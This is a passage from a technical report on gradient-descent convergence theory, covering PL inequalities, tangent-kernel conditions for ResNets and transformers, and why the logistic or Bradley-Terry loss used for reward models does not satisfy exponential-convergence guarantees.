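With an extra unit, two of the trained units can together reproduce one teacher unit, with both weight vectors pointing in the teacher's direction v and adding up to v. If the two vectors are tilted by a small amount ε in opposite directions, so that they still add up to v, the output stays exactly right wherever both units are active or both are inactive. Errors appear only in a thin wedge of inputs where one unit is active and the other isn't. The probability of an input landing in the wedge and the size of the errors there are both proportional to ε, so the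 loss, which averages the squared errors, is proportional to ε³. The gradient averages the errors themselves, so its length is at most proportional to ε², and its squared length to ε⁴. The ratio of the squared gradient to the loss is therefore at most proportional to ε, so no positive PL constant can hold as ε goes to zero.

This result differs from the theorem of Liu and colleagues because an expected loss over a continuous distribution in effect has infinitely many targets, more than the number of parameters in any finite network. With a finite training set, a sufficiently thin wedge contains no training examples, so the loss at these points is exactly zero. But a larger training set has examples in thinner wedges, which suggests that the constant could worsen as developers train a network of fixed size on more data.

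Training can succeed without the inequality. In earlier experiments on this network, Safran and Shamir found that gradient descent often got stuck in poor local minima when the number of units matched the teacher's. One extra unit made this much rarer, and with two extra units they saw no failures in networks of up to 20 units. Safran and colleagues partly explained this by proving that, under a condition on the size of the weights, splitting a suitable unit in two turns a poor local minimum into a saddle point, from which the loss can fall further. They also showed that most directions away from a minimiser lead to nearby points that satisfy a related condition.

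### Guarantees at fixed width

If extreme width is unrealistic, a proof can instead demand more of the starting point. Chatterjee (2026), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a criterion for any twice continuously differentiable loss f that is never negative. Take a ball of radius r around the starting point x₀, and let α be the smallest value of ‖∇f‖²/f in the ball, leaving out points where f is zero. If

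4f(x₀) < r²α

then gradient flow stays in the ball and converges exponentially to a point with zero loss. Gradient descent does the same if its steps are small enough. Chatterjee doesn't need to assume that the ball contains a perfect solution, because the criterion implies it. In the notation used earlier, α is 2μ, so the criterion requires the longest possible path, √(2f(x₀)/μ), to be shorter than the radius.

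For the two-layer network with loss f = ½(ab − 1)², the ratio ‖∇f‖²/f equals 2(a² + b²). At a = 1.5 and b = 1, the loss is 0.125, so the left side of the criterion is 0.5. In a ball of radius 0.5 around this point, α is at least 3.39, so the right side is at least 0.85 and the criterion holds. It fails at a = b = 0.1, where the left side is 1.96, because any ball large enough to help would contain the saddle at zero, which would make α zero. Gradient descent with small steps still converges from a = b = 0.1 to the perfect solution a = b = 1, so failure of the criterion is little help in predicting what training will do.

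Chatterjee verified the criterion for feedforward networks of any fixed width and depth, trained with squared error. The activation functions have to be smooth and strictly increasing, and the input vectors have to be linearly independent, so there can't be more examples than input dimensions. Training also starts from an unusual point, with the first layer's weights at zero, the other hidden layers' weights positive, and the output weights large. The positive weights prevent gradient contributions from different paths through the network from cancelling out.

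Chatterjee says the theorem doesn't cover the usual case in deep learning, where there are far more training examples than input dimensions. A small network that reads a language model's final activation vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, would violate the condition if it were trained on 82,000 examples.

Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, place the condition on the tangent kernel instead of on the data. They consider feedforward networks of finite width, squared error and a region of radius r around the start. If the kernel is positive at the start and changes by at most C per unit of distance, the loss satisfies the inequality in the region with

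μ = λ₀ − Cr

as long as this number is positive. They then prove exponential convergence for a fixed step size, but they assume that gradient descent stays in the region. This is a strong assumption. If the loss falls to zero while the parameters stay in a closed, bounded region, the region must contain a perfect fit. Their earlier work proved that the path stays inside, but for step sizes that decrease over time, and with a slower rate of convergence.

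For gradient flow, the bound on path length can replace that assumption, but only if the initial loss is small. The path stays within radius r if f(x₀) is below r²(λ₀ − Cr)/2. A larger radius gives the path more room but weakens the constant, and the best compromise, r = 2λ₀/(3C), allows an initial loss of up to

2λ₀³/(27C²)

With λ₀ = 0.1 and C = 0.5, the initial loss can be at most about 0.0003, and halving λ₀ cuts this limit to an eighth. Very wide networks have a small C, which raises the limit, but a network of ordinary width has to start very close to a perfect fit.

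Most of these results depend on squared error, but Xu and colleagues allow a wider range of losses for two-layer linear networks. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex as a function of the product of the two weight matrices. The hidden layer can be finite but must be wide enough not to restrict that product. They prove that the inequality holds at each step of training with a constant that depends on the current weights. A suitable schedule of step sizes keeps this constant from shrinking toward zero, so the loss converges exponentially. When the two layers are single weights a and b, the constant is a² + b² times the PL constant of the loss as a function of ab. Their assumptions don't cover the plain logistic loss, which is not strongly convex, but do cover it if developers add a penalty on the size of the product matrix. Linear networks can represent only linear functions, so the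 result mainly shows how multiplying layers changes the loss landscape.

Samuel Daudin and François Delarue (2025) studied idealised ResNets with a continuum of layers and parameters described by a probability distribution. They added an entropy term to the loss, which favours spread-out distributions, and proved that for an open and dense set of data distributions there is a unique, stable global minimiser with a local PL inequality around it. Gradient descent converges exponentially if it starts close enough to that minimiser, but the theorem doesn't show that training gets that close. The minimiser is also for the loss with the entropy term, so it may not minimise the training loss without that term.

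### Theorems for transformers

Current reward models are usually transformers. These networks alternate attention layers, which mix information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Attention makes the tangent kernel harder to analyse because each output depends on all the tokens through a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. According to the survey in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), nearly all convergence theorems for softmax attention concern a single layer. The two exceptions it lists are for networks whose layers are trained one at a time.

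Three theorems establish exponential convergence for squared error on fairly general data. Yongtao Wu and colleagues published one in 2023. The others are in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026).

| Theorem | Network | Width | What trains | Starting point |
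|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One attention layer followed by a ReLU | Grows with the square of the number of examples | Attention and output weights; the feed-forward matrices are fixed | Random, with common scalings |
| Qin and colleagues | One layer with one attention head, a feed-forward part and skip connections | Finite | All six weight matrices | Loss below a threshold |
| Barboni and colleagues | Infinitely many attention layers, no feed-forward parts | Any number of heads that keeps the kernel positive, or infinitely many | Query and value weights; the key matrix is fixed | Loss below a threshold |

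*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) says that the theorem of Wu and colleagues uses a width quadratic in the number of training examples, which is sufficient for exponential convergence. For 82,000 examples, the square is about 6.7 billion, ignoring constant factors. Layers in real language models are typically thousands or tens of thousands of units wide.

Qin and colleagues include more of a real transformer's parts but leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. They call their result local because the initial loss has to be small. Their convergence rate depends on the smallest singular value of the feed-forward part's hidden activations. For this value to control every possible pattern of errors, the feed-forward part needs at least as many hidden units as the training set has tokens, because each token has its own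 target in their set-up. This is the same rule about parameters and targets, applied to one weight matrix.

Their analysis also gives a reason skip connections help. In the extreme case where attention gives every token the same average of all the tokens, its output matrix has rank one, so the relevant singular value and the guaranteed rate are both zero. A skip connection adds the original tokens back, which restores the rank. Qin and colleagues computed the ratio that governs the guaranteed rate for a one-layer transformer trained on weather data. At the start of training, it was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ without skip connections and 0.56 with them, and the network with them trained faster.

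Barboni and colleagues extend an earlier theorem on ResNets by Barboni, Peyré and Vialard. Unusually, their result covers many layers that train together, and it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. It requires the initial loss to be below a constant times λ₀³/N³, where N is the number of training examples and λ₀ is now averaged over the layers. As in the fixed-width calculation, the cube of λ₀ comes from the trade-off between the radius and the PL constant. Ten times as many examples lower the threshold by a factor of 1,000, even if λ₀ stays the same.

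They also prove that the kernel is positive for almost all finite sets of tokens. But they mainly analyze this question for networks whose value matrices start at zero. Such a network initially returns each input token unchanged, so the initial loss is small only if the targets are already close to the inputs. The abstract describes the result as eliminating spurious local minima from the landscape, which is a stronger claim than the theorem, because convergence from starting points with a very small loss doesn't rule out poor minima elsewhere.

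Other theorems restrict the task to guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (2026) covers a one-layer transformer that trains its value matrix and a combined key-query matrix. The loss is the expected squared error over normally distributed inputs, with targets generated by a teacher model, much as in the work of Safran and colleagues. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a one-layer transformer that learns to fit a classifier to examples in its prompt. The proof reduces the training loss to a function of two numbers and establishes the PL inequality in a region around a minimum of that function. This function is simple enough to analyse directly, but no similar reduction is available for preferences between texts.

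*Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) is about a transformer that learns to carry out an optimisation algorithm in several intermediate steps. The kernel bound behind the paper's PL inequality holds only after an initial period of training, so a tangent kernel that looks poor at the start doesn't rule out fast convergence later. In the second stage of training, however, the guaranteed time to get within ε of the lowest loss grows as a power of 1/ε, so the guaranteed convergence is slower than exponential.

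Two further results do not assume a positive tangent kernel. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* replaces this assumption with an explicit width requirement that keeps the network near its starting point. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) considers a single attention layer as the number of heads goes to infinity. It shows that if gradient flow converges and the initial parameters are spread over the whole space, the limit is a global minimiser. The theorem does not establish that the flow converges, and it gives no rate.

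A reward model at the start of training meets neither of the usual starting conditions. Its weights are not random, and its loss typically starts near 0.69 per pair because its new scoring layer has not yet learned to rank responses. The theorems for networks of ordinary width require a starting loss close to zero.

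## What is the expressivity condition on residual blocks, and can it be checked for a reward model?

Transformers and ResNets consist mainly of residual blocks, layers that add their output to their input. The expressivity condition requires each block to be flexible enough to move the training examples independently of one another. Under this condition, *On global convergence of ResNets* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2021) proves a local PL inequality for very deep residual networks. Earlier theorems on deep ResNets required wider layers as the number of layers grew, so they didn't cover the limit of infinite depth.

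The expressivity condition describes which functions a ResNet's residual blocks can compute. "Residual" here refers to the change that a block adds to its input, rather than the statistical meaning, which is the difference between a prediction and its target. The condition doesn't depend on the targets or on the size of the fitting errors.

### An infinitely deep ResNet

A ResNet with D blocks starts from a vector z and repeatedly replaces it with z + v(z)/D, where each block has its own function v. As D grows, the steps get smaller and the vector's route through the network approaches a smooth curve. Barboni and colleagues study this limit. Their network maps an input x to the starting point Ax, moves it according to

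dz/dt = v_t(z), for depth t from 0 to 1

and outputs Bz, where z is now the end point. The matrices A and B stay fixed during training.

Each block has the form v(z) = Wφ(z), where φ(z) is a fixed list of nonlinear features and training adjusts only the matrix W. If φ(z) = σ(Uz) for an activation function σ, this is an ordinary two-layer block whose inner weights U never change. Each block's output is linear in W, but the whole network is still nonlinear in its trained parameters because later blocks act on the outputs of earlier ones.

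One of the theorem's two assumptions about the blocks is regularity, which means that a block's output, slope and curvature never exceed a constant κ times the size of W. ReLU violates this assumption because it has a kink at zero.

Suppose the N training examples have reached the points z₁, …, z_N at some depth, and let K be the matrix with entries K_ij = φ(z_i)·φ(z_j). The expressivity condition requires the smallest eigenvalue of K to be at least some positive number λ(δ) whenever the points are at least δ apart. It also requires the largest eigenvalue to stay below a fixed bound Λ.

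If the smallest eigenvalue is positive, for any choice of N velocities, some W gives every point its chosen velocity. The squared size of that W is at most the sum of the squared velocities divided by the eigenvalue. A tiny eigenvalue therefore means the block can give some examples different velocities only with very large weights.

For example, with features that correspond to a Gaussian kernel, φ(z)·φ(z′) equals exp(−d²/2) for points at distance d. With two points, the smallest eigenvalue of K is 1 − exp(−d²/2), which is 0.39 at distance 1, 0.005 at distance 0.1 and 0.00005 at distance 0.01. Barboni and colleagues say that λ(δ) is hard to work out analytically for many points, even with this kernel.

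The condition also needs at least as many features as examples, since the rank of K can't exceed the number of features. A set of 82,000 preference pairs contains up to 164,000 different responses, so every block would need up to 164,000 features.

### From the blocks to a local PL inequality

The proof tracks each example's position as it passes through the network. At a given depth, let p_i be the gradient of the loss with respect to the position of example i. The squared norm of the gradient with respect to the weights at that depth is the sum of K_ij p_i·p_j over all pairs of examples. This sum is at least the smallest eigenvalue of K times the sum of the ‖p_i‖².

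This bound could become small in two ways. The examples could drift close together, which lowers the eigenvalue, or the p_i could fade on their way back from the output. The regularity assumption limits both effects. If R is the root-mean-square size of W over the depth of the network, distances between examples and lengths of the p_i each shrink by a factor of at most e^(κR). The loss f, which is half the average squared error, therefore satisfies

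½‖∇f‖² ≥ m(R) f, where m(R) = (b²/N) λ(aδ e^(−κR)) e^(−2κR)

Here δ is the smallest distance between two training inputs, and a and b are the smallest singular values of A and of B transposed.

The guaranteed constant m(R) can fall very quickly as R grows. For the Gaussian kernel, κ is 2 + √3, or about 3.73. With two examples at distance 1 and a = b = 1, m(R) falls from about 0.2 at R = 0 to about 0.00000008 at R = 1. The actual ratio of squared gradient to loss may be far larger than this worst-case bound.

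### No bad critical points, but no guaranteed convergence

Since m(R) is positive for every finite R, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. But m(R) tends to zero as the weights grow. Barboni and colleagues point out that if the weights diverge, the loss may fall more slowly than exponentially or even converge to a positive value. They cite an earlier example of gradient descent failing on a linear ResNet.

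For example, suppose the points move along a line, A = B = 1, and the network has to send input 0 to 1 and input 1 to 0. Two points that follow the same differential equation can't pass through each other. In a plane they could go around each other, but on a line the output for input 0 always stays below the output for input 1. The loss therefore stays above 1/8, which it approaches as both outputs approach ½. With Gaussian-kernel features, both assumptions still hold, so there are no critical points. If the weights stayed bounded during gradient flow, the inequality would force the loss to zero, which is impossible, so the weights must grow without limit while the loss stays above 1/8.

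To rule out such runs, the theorem requires a small initial loss f₀. If training starts with all the weights W at zero and the singular values of A and B are all 1, the condition is that some radius R satisfies

√(8NΛf₀) e^(3κR) ≤ R λ(δe^(−κR))

Gradient descent with small enough steps then stays within distance R of its start and converges exponentially to zero loss. With a Gaussian kernel and two examples at distance 1, the initial loss can be at most about 0.000002, even with the best choice of R. If the loss starts higher, the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Barboni and colleagues note that training often reaches a global minimum anyway, and say that explaining this in general is an open question.

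### The random Fourier features recipe

The initial loss can be larger if A and B are chosen to relax the condition. One option is to multiply both matrices by a large number α, which spreads the examples out and lets small changes in the weights produce large changes in the output. For the kernels in the paper, α must be on the order of N + log(N)/δ. Barboni and colleagues warn that this scaling keeps training close to its linear approximation, which can give poor results on new data.

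The other option is to copy the input into many coordinates, so that the points move in a space of dimension q. The sufficient dimension is of the order of

N⁴ + (log N)⁴/δ⁴

For 82,000 examples, the first term is about 4.5 × 10¹⁹. Halving the separation multiplies the second term by 16. The authors don't expect this bound to be the best possible, and their experiments converged with far smaller q.

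A Gaussian kernel has infinitely many features, so a practical network needs an approximation, such as random Fourier features. The developer draws random frequency vectors ω and uses cos(ω·z) and sin(ω·z) as features. With suitable scaling, the inner product of the features at z and z′ is the average of cos(ω·(z − z′)) over the draws. If the frequencies are drawn from a standard normal distribution, this average approaches the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2) as the number of draws grows, where d is the distance between z and z′.

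The error in each entry of K shrinks like one over the square root of the number of features. Errors across a row of N entries can add up, so keeping the smallest eigenvalue within ε of its ideal value takes an accuracy of about ε/N per entry, and hence a number of features proportional to N²/ε². Controlling the slopes and curvatures of the blocks adds a further requirement. For a fixed probability of success, the theorem asks for a number of features of the order of

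q⁸ + qN² log‖A‖

With the first choice of A and B, q is the number of inputs plus the number of outputs, and the separation enters only through the logarithm. For input vectors with 4,096 entries and a single score, q⁸ is about 8 × 10²⁸. With the second choice, q grows as 1/δ⁴ when the examples are close together, so halving their separation multiplies q⁸ by about four billion. The width is polynomial in N and 1/δ, as the paper states, but nobody could build a network that wide. Sharper probability bounds could reduce the requirement, according to the paper.

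### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Barboni and colleagues tested much smaller versions of the network on MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They compared blocks with fixed inner weights, as in the theorem, to blocks in which training adjusts both layers.

| Data and set-up | Test accuracy with fixed inner weights | Effect of training the inner weights too |
|---|---|---|
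| MNIST, untrained input and output networks | Up to 98% | About 1 percentage point higher |
| MNIST, pretrained input and output networks | Over 99% | About 0.5 points higher |
| CIFAR-10, 10 or 20 layers in the main block | Up to 88% | Similar |
| CIFAR-10, one layer in the main block | 82% | 84% |

The original ResNet-18, which has normalisation layers, can reach 94% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the training loss converged clearly worse with four input channels than with eight or 32. This agrees with the theory, in which extra dimensions relax the condition on the initial loss. But the number of features rose with the number of channels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dimension from the effect of more parameters.

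These runs show that fixing the inner weights reduces accuracy only slightly on easy image tasks. They don't test the theorem, because they used ReLU, cross-entropy and random batches, none of which the theorem covers. They also tracked loss and accuracy but not the PL constant.

### How a transformer reward model differs

| Assumption in the 2021 theorem | Typical transformer reward model | Status |
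|---|---|---|
| Each example is one vector | Each example is a sequence of tokens that interact through attention | The authors' 2026 theorem covers attention |
| The input map A and output map B stay fixed | Training adjusts the token embeddings and the scoring layer | The authors expect a trained B to be manageable and a trained A to be harder |
| Blocks are linear in their trained parameters | Training adjusts the inner and outer weights of each block | The authors' 2024 theorem drops this assumption |
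| No normalisation layers | Normalisation throughout the network | The later theorems also leave them out |
| Squared error, or another loss that satisfies the PL inequality in the outputs | Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't satisfy it | The 2026 theorem keeps this assumption |

Fixed embeddings would be the easiest assumption to meet, since a developer can freeze them. Normalisation is harder to avoid. Barboni and colleagues cite evidence that carefully initialised ResNets train well without it, but a reward model starts from a pretrained language model whose weights depend on its normalisation layers.

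Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024) concede in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* that linear blocks don't reflect how developers train ResNets. Their newer theorem allows training to adjust the inner weights as well. But the loss may then have saddles wherever a block's features are not spread out enough, so the inequality holds only around well-chosen starting points, and the initial loss must again be small. They contrast this with a 2023 theorem by Isobe, in which every critical point is a global minimum but the loss includes an extra penalty term.

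In their 2026 theorem on transformers, Barboni and colleagues show that an attention layer has a positive tangent kernel exactly when it meets an expressivity condition: small changes to the layer's parameters can approximate any continuous change to the token positions in all the training examples at once. Training still needs a good starting point when this condition holds, so *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026), a separate mathematical treatment, describes the result as a local convergence theorem.

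Attention matters for reward models because many of them read the score from a final marker token that is the same in every text. If that token were the input in the ResNet theorem, the separation δ would be zero. In the transformer theorem, examples can be distinguished by their surrounding tokens. However, the proof that this works for almost all finite sets of tokens assumes random draws from a continuous distribution, which never repeat a token. Real texts share many tokens because they draw on one vocabulary, so the proof doesn't establish the condition for a particular preference dataset.

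### What a check would take

The 2021 theorem doesn't apply to a transformer, but a developer could try to check the reward model's tangent kernel directly. Barboni and colleagues suggest this in their 2026 paper, saying that positivity is hard to ensure before training but can be checked numerically during it.

For a reward model, each row of the kernel corresponds to one comparison, and the relevant gradient is the gradient of the score difference r₁ − r₂. If the gradients of two comparisons have length 1 and cosine 0.999, the smallest eigenvalue of their two-by-two kernel is 0.001. Adding examples cannot raise a kernel's smallest eigenvalue, so with this one near-duplicate pair, the PL constant from the kernel bound is at most 0.001 for the entire dataset.

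Similar responses within a pair also make the kernel's smallest eigenvalue small. If the gradients for the two responses each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.999, the difference between them has squared length 0.002. This squared length is a diagonal entry of the kernel, and the smallest eigenvalue can't exceed any diagonal entry.

Rankings cause a more basic problem. Suppose an annotator ranks three responses A, B and C, and the developer trains on all three comparisons. The score difference between A and C is always the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so the gradients of the three differences are linearly dependent. This makes the kernel's smallest eigenvalue zero, however large the network is. With squared error, the developer could avoid this by computing the kernel for the separate responses. If that kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive,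 the PL inequality still holds, with the loss measured relative to the lowest value that any assignment of scores could give.

The direct computation is demanding but not unreasonable. For 100,000 comparisons and a model with 8 billion parameters, storing every gradient at four bytes per number takes about 3.2 petabytes, though the finished kernel takes up only 40 gigabytes. The full kernel is the sum of the kernels for the separate weight matrices, so a developer can process one matrix at a time. The gradients for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix take about 6.7 terabytes.

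The inner products require about 8 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At 500 tokens per text and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 times as many as one training pass requires. A company that can train the model could run this check once, but hardly at every step. The layer-by-layer kernel in the 2026 transformer theorem is much larger because it has a row for every token. With 100 million tokens, one layer's kernel would take 40 petabytes to store.

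Rounding error is another obstacle. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, computed eigenvalues can be off by roughly one ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue. If 100,000 gradients of length 1 have an average cosine of 0.5, the largest eigenvalue is at least about 50,000, so the error could be about 0.005, which is too large to reliably distinguish a smallest eigenvalue of 0.001 from zero.

The obvious shortcuts mostly give bounds in the wrong direction:

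- A random sample of comparisons gives a smallest eigenvalue at least as high as that of the whole dataset. It can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.
- Iterative methods such as the Lanczos algorithm avoid storing the kernel, since they need only its products with trial vectors, each of which costs about two passes over the data. Their estimates approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, often slowly when many eigenvalues are close to zero.
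- Random projection compresses each gradient to, say, 10,000 numbers and changes cosines by only about 0.01. But a kernel built from 10,000 numbers per comparison has rank at most 10,000, so for 100,000 comparisons its smallest eigenvalue is always zero.
- Using only some of the weight matrices gives a valid lower bound, because the other matrices can only raise the smallest eigenvalue. This is the most promising shortcut, but the bound may be far too low.

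Theoretical bounds avoid the computation but need assumptions that preference data violate. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) analyses deep ReLU networks whose inputs are random vectors. Such vectors are typically almost at right angles, with cosines of around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, but two responses to the same prompt share much of their text, so their input vectors can be nearly parallel. *PC Layer* (2026) derives bounds from the singular values of the weight matrices, which are quick to compute, but only for linear networks with no more examples than input dimensions.

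### Measurements on language models

A common summary of a kernel is its condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) computed it for language models before training to predict the performance of low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters. They report that the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with performance when the linear approximation is good.

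A larger condition number also slows training. With squared error, a fixed kernel and a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, the number of steps needed to halve the slowest-shrinking part of the error is about 0.69 times the condition number, or about 690,000 steps for a condition number of one million.

*RoCoFT* (2024) reports kernels for language models on 16-shot and 64-shot tasks, which have very few labelled examples. Kernels built from one row or one column of each weight matrix mostly differed from the full kernel by 5 to 15%. This is a good approximation for many purposes, but a 5% error in the whole kernel matrix can be much larger than that matrix's smallest eigenvalue.

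*Spectral Reach* (2026) computed all the eigenvalues for a Llama model with 3.8 million parameters, before and after training. To make this feasible, it used a single text with 256 token positions and 40 vocabulary entries, which gives 10,240 outputs. The reward model in the estimate above has about 2,000 times as many parameters and uses 100,000 comparisons from different texts.

### The rest of the training path

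Even an exact measurement at the pretrained weights applies only to those weights. In the 2026 transformer theorem, the bound on how fast the smallest eigenvalue can change is proportional to the number of examples. For the same starting eigenvalue, a larger dataset therefore shrinks the region that an initial check can certify. The theorem requires a very small initial loss to keep the training path short enough to stay in this region, but a new reward model's initial loss isn't that small.

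A developer could repeat the check at saved checkpoints, but the eigenvalue might fall between them, and the results would arrive only as training proceeds. By the end of training, the loss itself is more informative. The Bradley-Terry loss can't go below zero, so a final training loss of 0.01 is within 0.01 of the global minimum regardless of the kernel. A final loss of 0.3 is harder to interpret, because it could come from contradictory labels or incomplete training. The kernel bound can't distinguish these cases either, since it measures the gap from zero, and the loss can't reach zero when labels contradict each other.

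## Does the loss used for reward models and classifiers satisfy the inequality?

The logistic loss violates the PL inequality even as a function of a single number. The exponential convergence rates proved for squared error therefore don't carry over to ordinary reward models and oversight classifiers. Training may still approach the lowest loss, but how fast it does so and whether any finite parameter setting attains that loss depend on the labels.

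### The logistic loss on its own

The margin m of a training example is the score gap r₁ − r₂ for a reward model, and the score z for a classifier, with its sign reversed on harmless examples. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope is −σ(−m). Since the infimum of the loss is zero, the PL inequality would require the squared slope divided by the loss to be at least 2μ at every margin.

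| Margin m | Loss | Squared slope | Squared slope ÷ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| −10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |

The ratio of the squared slope to the loss peaks at about 0.41 near m = −1 and tends to zero on both sides, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality for all m. At large negative margins, the slope approaches −1 while the loss keeps growing, so the ratio is about 1/|m|. At large positive margins, the slope, the loss and the ratio all shrink like e^(−m).

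The failure at negative margins does little harm, because a badly misranked pair still has a slope close to −1 and its loss falls steadily, as in the saturated version of the inequality. The failure at positive margins rules out even the local version, as the same kind of failure did for e^(−x), because it occurs right next to the lowest loss, where exponential convergence should set in.

*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) gives a weaker guarantee for wide networks trained with cross-entropy than for those trained with a loss that satisfies the PL inequality as a function of the network's outputs. With such a loss, the number of steps needed to bring the error below ε grows only as log(1/ε). With cross-entropy, the guarantee is only that the network will classify every training example correctly. This takes at most a constant times n⁶D²/δ² steps, where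 n is the number of examples, D the number of layers and δ the smallest separation between examples. For 82,000 examples, n⁶ alone is about 3 × 10²⁹. Perfect accuracy also doesn't guarantee a low loss. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly by a gap of 0.01 has a loss of 0.69.

### When the model can rank every pair correctly

Suppose some parameter setting ranks every training pair correctly. The score is w·h + c, so multiplying the weights w by 10 multiplies every margin by 10. If the smallest margin was 1, the loss is now at most about 0.000045. Larger multiples bring it as close to zero as we like, but no finite setting reaches zero. Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018) prove this in *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* for linear models on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without mistakes. Extra parameters make it easier to reach a minimum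 under squared error, but under the logistic loss they make it more likely that no minimum exists.

If gradient flow on a single margin m starts from m = 0, the margin at time t satisfies m + e^m = t + 1, so the loss falls slowly.

| Time | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.00010 |

Each tenfold reduction in the loss takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the loss falls roughly as 1/t. The margin grows without limit, but only logarithmically. With two layers, where the margin is a product ab of two equal weights, the loss falls slightly faster, roughly as 1/(2t log t), but this is still much slower than exponential decay.

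A weaker inequality accounts for this rate. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *On Generalization of Decentralized Learning with Separable Data*, assume that, for some positive constant τ,

‖∇f‖ ≥ τ f

The PL inequality bounds the squared gradient by the loss, whereas this one bounds the gradient itself. When f is small, the difference is large. Along gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇f‖², which is now only guaranteed to be at least τ²f². It follows that

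f(t) ≤ 1 / (1/f(0) + τ²t)

The proof for a linear model works because the gradients of separable examples can't cancel each other out. Let x be an example's feature vector, with its sign reversed if the label is "harmless". For a preference pair, x is the difference between the two responses' features. If the data are separable, some direction v of length 1 satisfies v·x ≥ γ > 0 for every example. Each example's negative gradient then has a component along v of at least γσ(−m), so the length of the average gradient is at least γ times the average of σ(−m). Once every margin is positive, σ(−m) is at least 0.72 times the loss, which gives the weaker inequality with τ = 0.72γ. With γ = 0.1, if the loss is 0.69 when the margins become positive, the inequality guarantees a loss below 0.001 only after about 190,000 units of time.

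In their main text, Taheri and Thrampoulidis list the logistic loss among the losses that satisfy the weaker inequality everywhere. In the appendix, they prove this for the exponential loss, but for the logistic loss they prove only the bound by the average of σ(−m). The inequality can't hold everywhere for the logistic loss, because its gradient is bounded while the loss of a misranked pair is not. But gradient flow never raises the loss, so the inequality holds along any given run, with a τ that depends on the starting loss.

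The same reasoning applies to a network if the smallest eigenvalue of its tangent kernel stays above λ for n preference pairs. The gradient norm is then at least √(λ/n) times the average of σ(−m), and the loss again falls at least as fast as 1/t. But the usual proof that training stays where the kernel is positive relies on a finite path to a minimiser, and here the path is infinitely long. A developer who only wants a loss of 0.001 needs margins of about 7, so a sufficiently wide network might reach that loss before leaving the region. The relaxed condition of Liu and colleagues suits this case because it requires the inequality only above some loss ε. On a single pair, however, its constant is about ε/2, so the number of steps grows at least as fast as 1/ε instead of log(1/ε).

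Changing the algorithm can restore the exponential rate. If the length of each step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇f‖, which is at least τf, so it decays exponentially. Taheri and Thrampoulidis developed such a method for data spread over several machines. On synthetic data, it came close to its final test accuracy after about 300 steps, or 50 with momentum, while ordinary gradient descent was much slower. The argument for exponential decay doesn't cover AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step separately.

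### Ford's condition for a finite solution

Long before reward models existed, statisticians studied cases where the Bradley-Terry model's loss has no minimiser. The original model gives each item a positive strength p. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the now common version with scores r = log p, which can be any real number. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that the best-fitting win probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite scores can produce. They analyse the problem with results on separability, since the Bradley-Terry model is a special case of logistic regression.

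Lester Ford Jr. gave the exact condition for a finite solution in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) states that however we split the items into two nonempty groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the same condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. The condition holds if we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. A single undefeated item violates it, and there is then no finite solution because raising that item's score always lowers the loss.

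Preference datasets that compare each response only once can never meet this condition, because every preferred response is undefeated, whatever the annotators chose. Sun and colleagues describe such datasets as typical in reward modelling, with N/2 comparisons for N responses. They contrast them with a chatbot ranking that has more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 models. Having one annotator rank several responses to the same prompt doesn't help, because the top response is still undefeated. Only repeated comparisons with different outcomes, or cycles, can produce a finite solution.

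How many repetitions would be enough? *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives a simple sufficient condition: the comparisons connect all the items, and in every pair that annotators compared, each item has won at least once. If they compare every pair of n items at least L times, and the strongest item is κ times as strong as the weakest, this happens with probability at least

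1 − n(n − 1) (κ/(1 + κ))^L

With ten responses and κ = 3, meaning the best beats the worst 75% of the time, 27 comparisons of each pair, or 1,215 per prompt, bring this bound above 95%.

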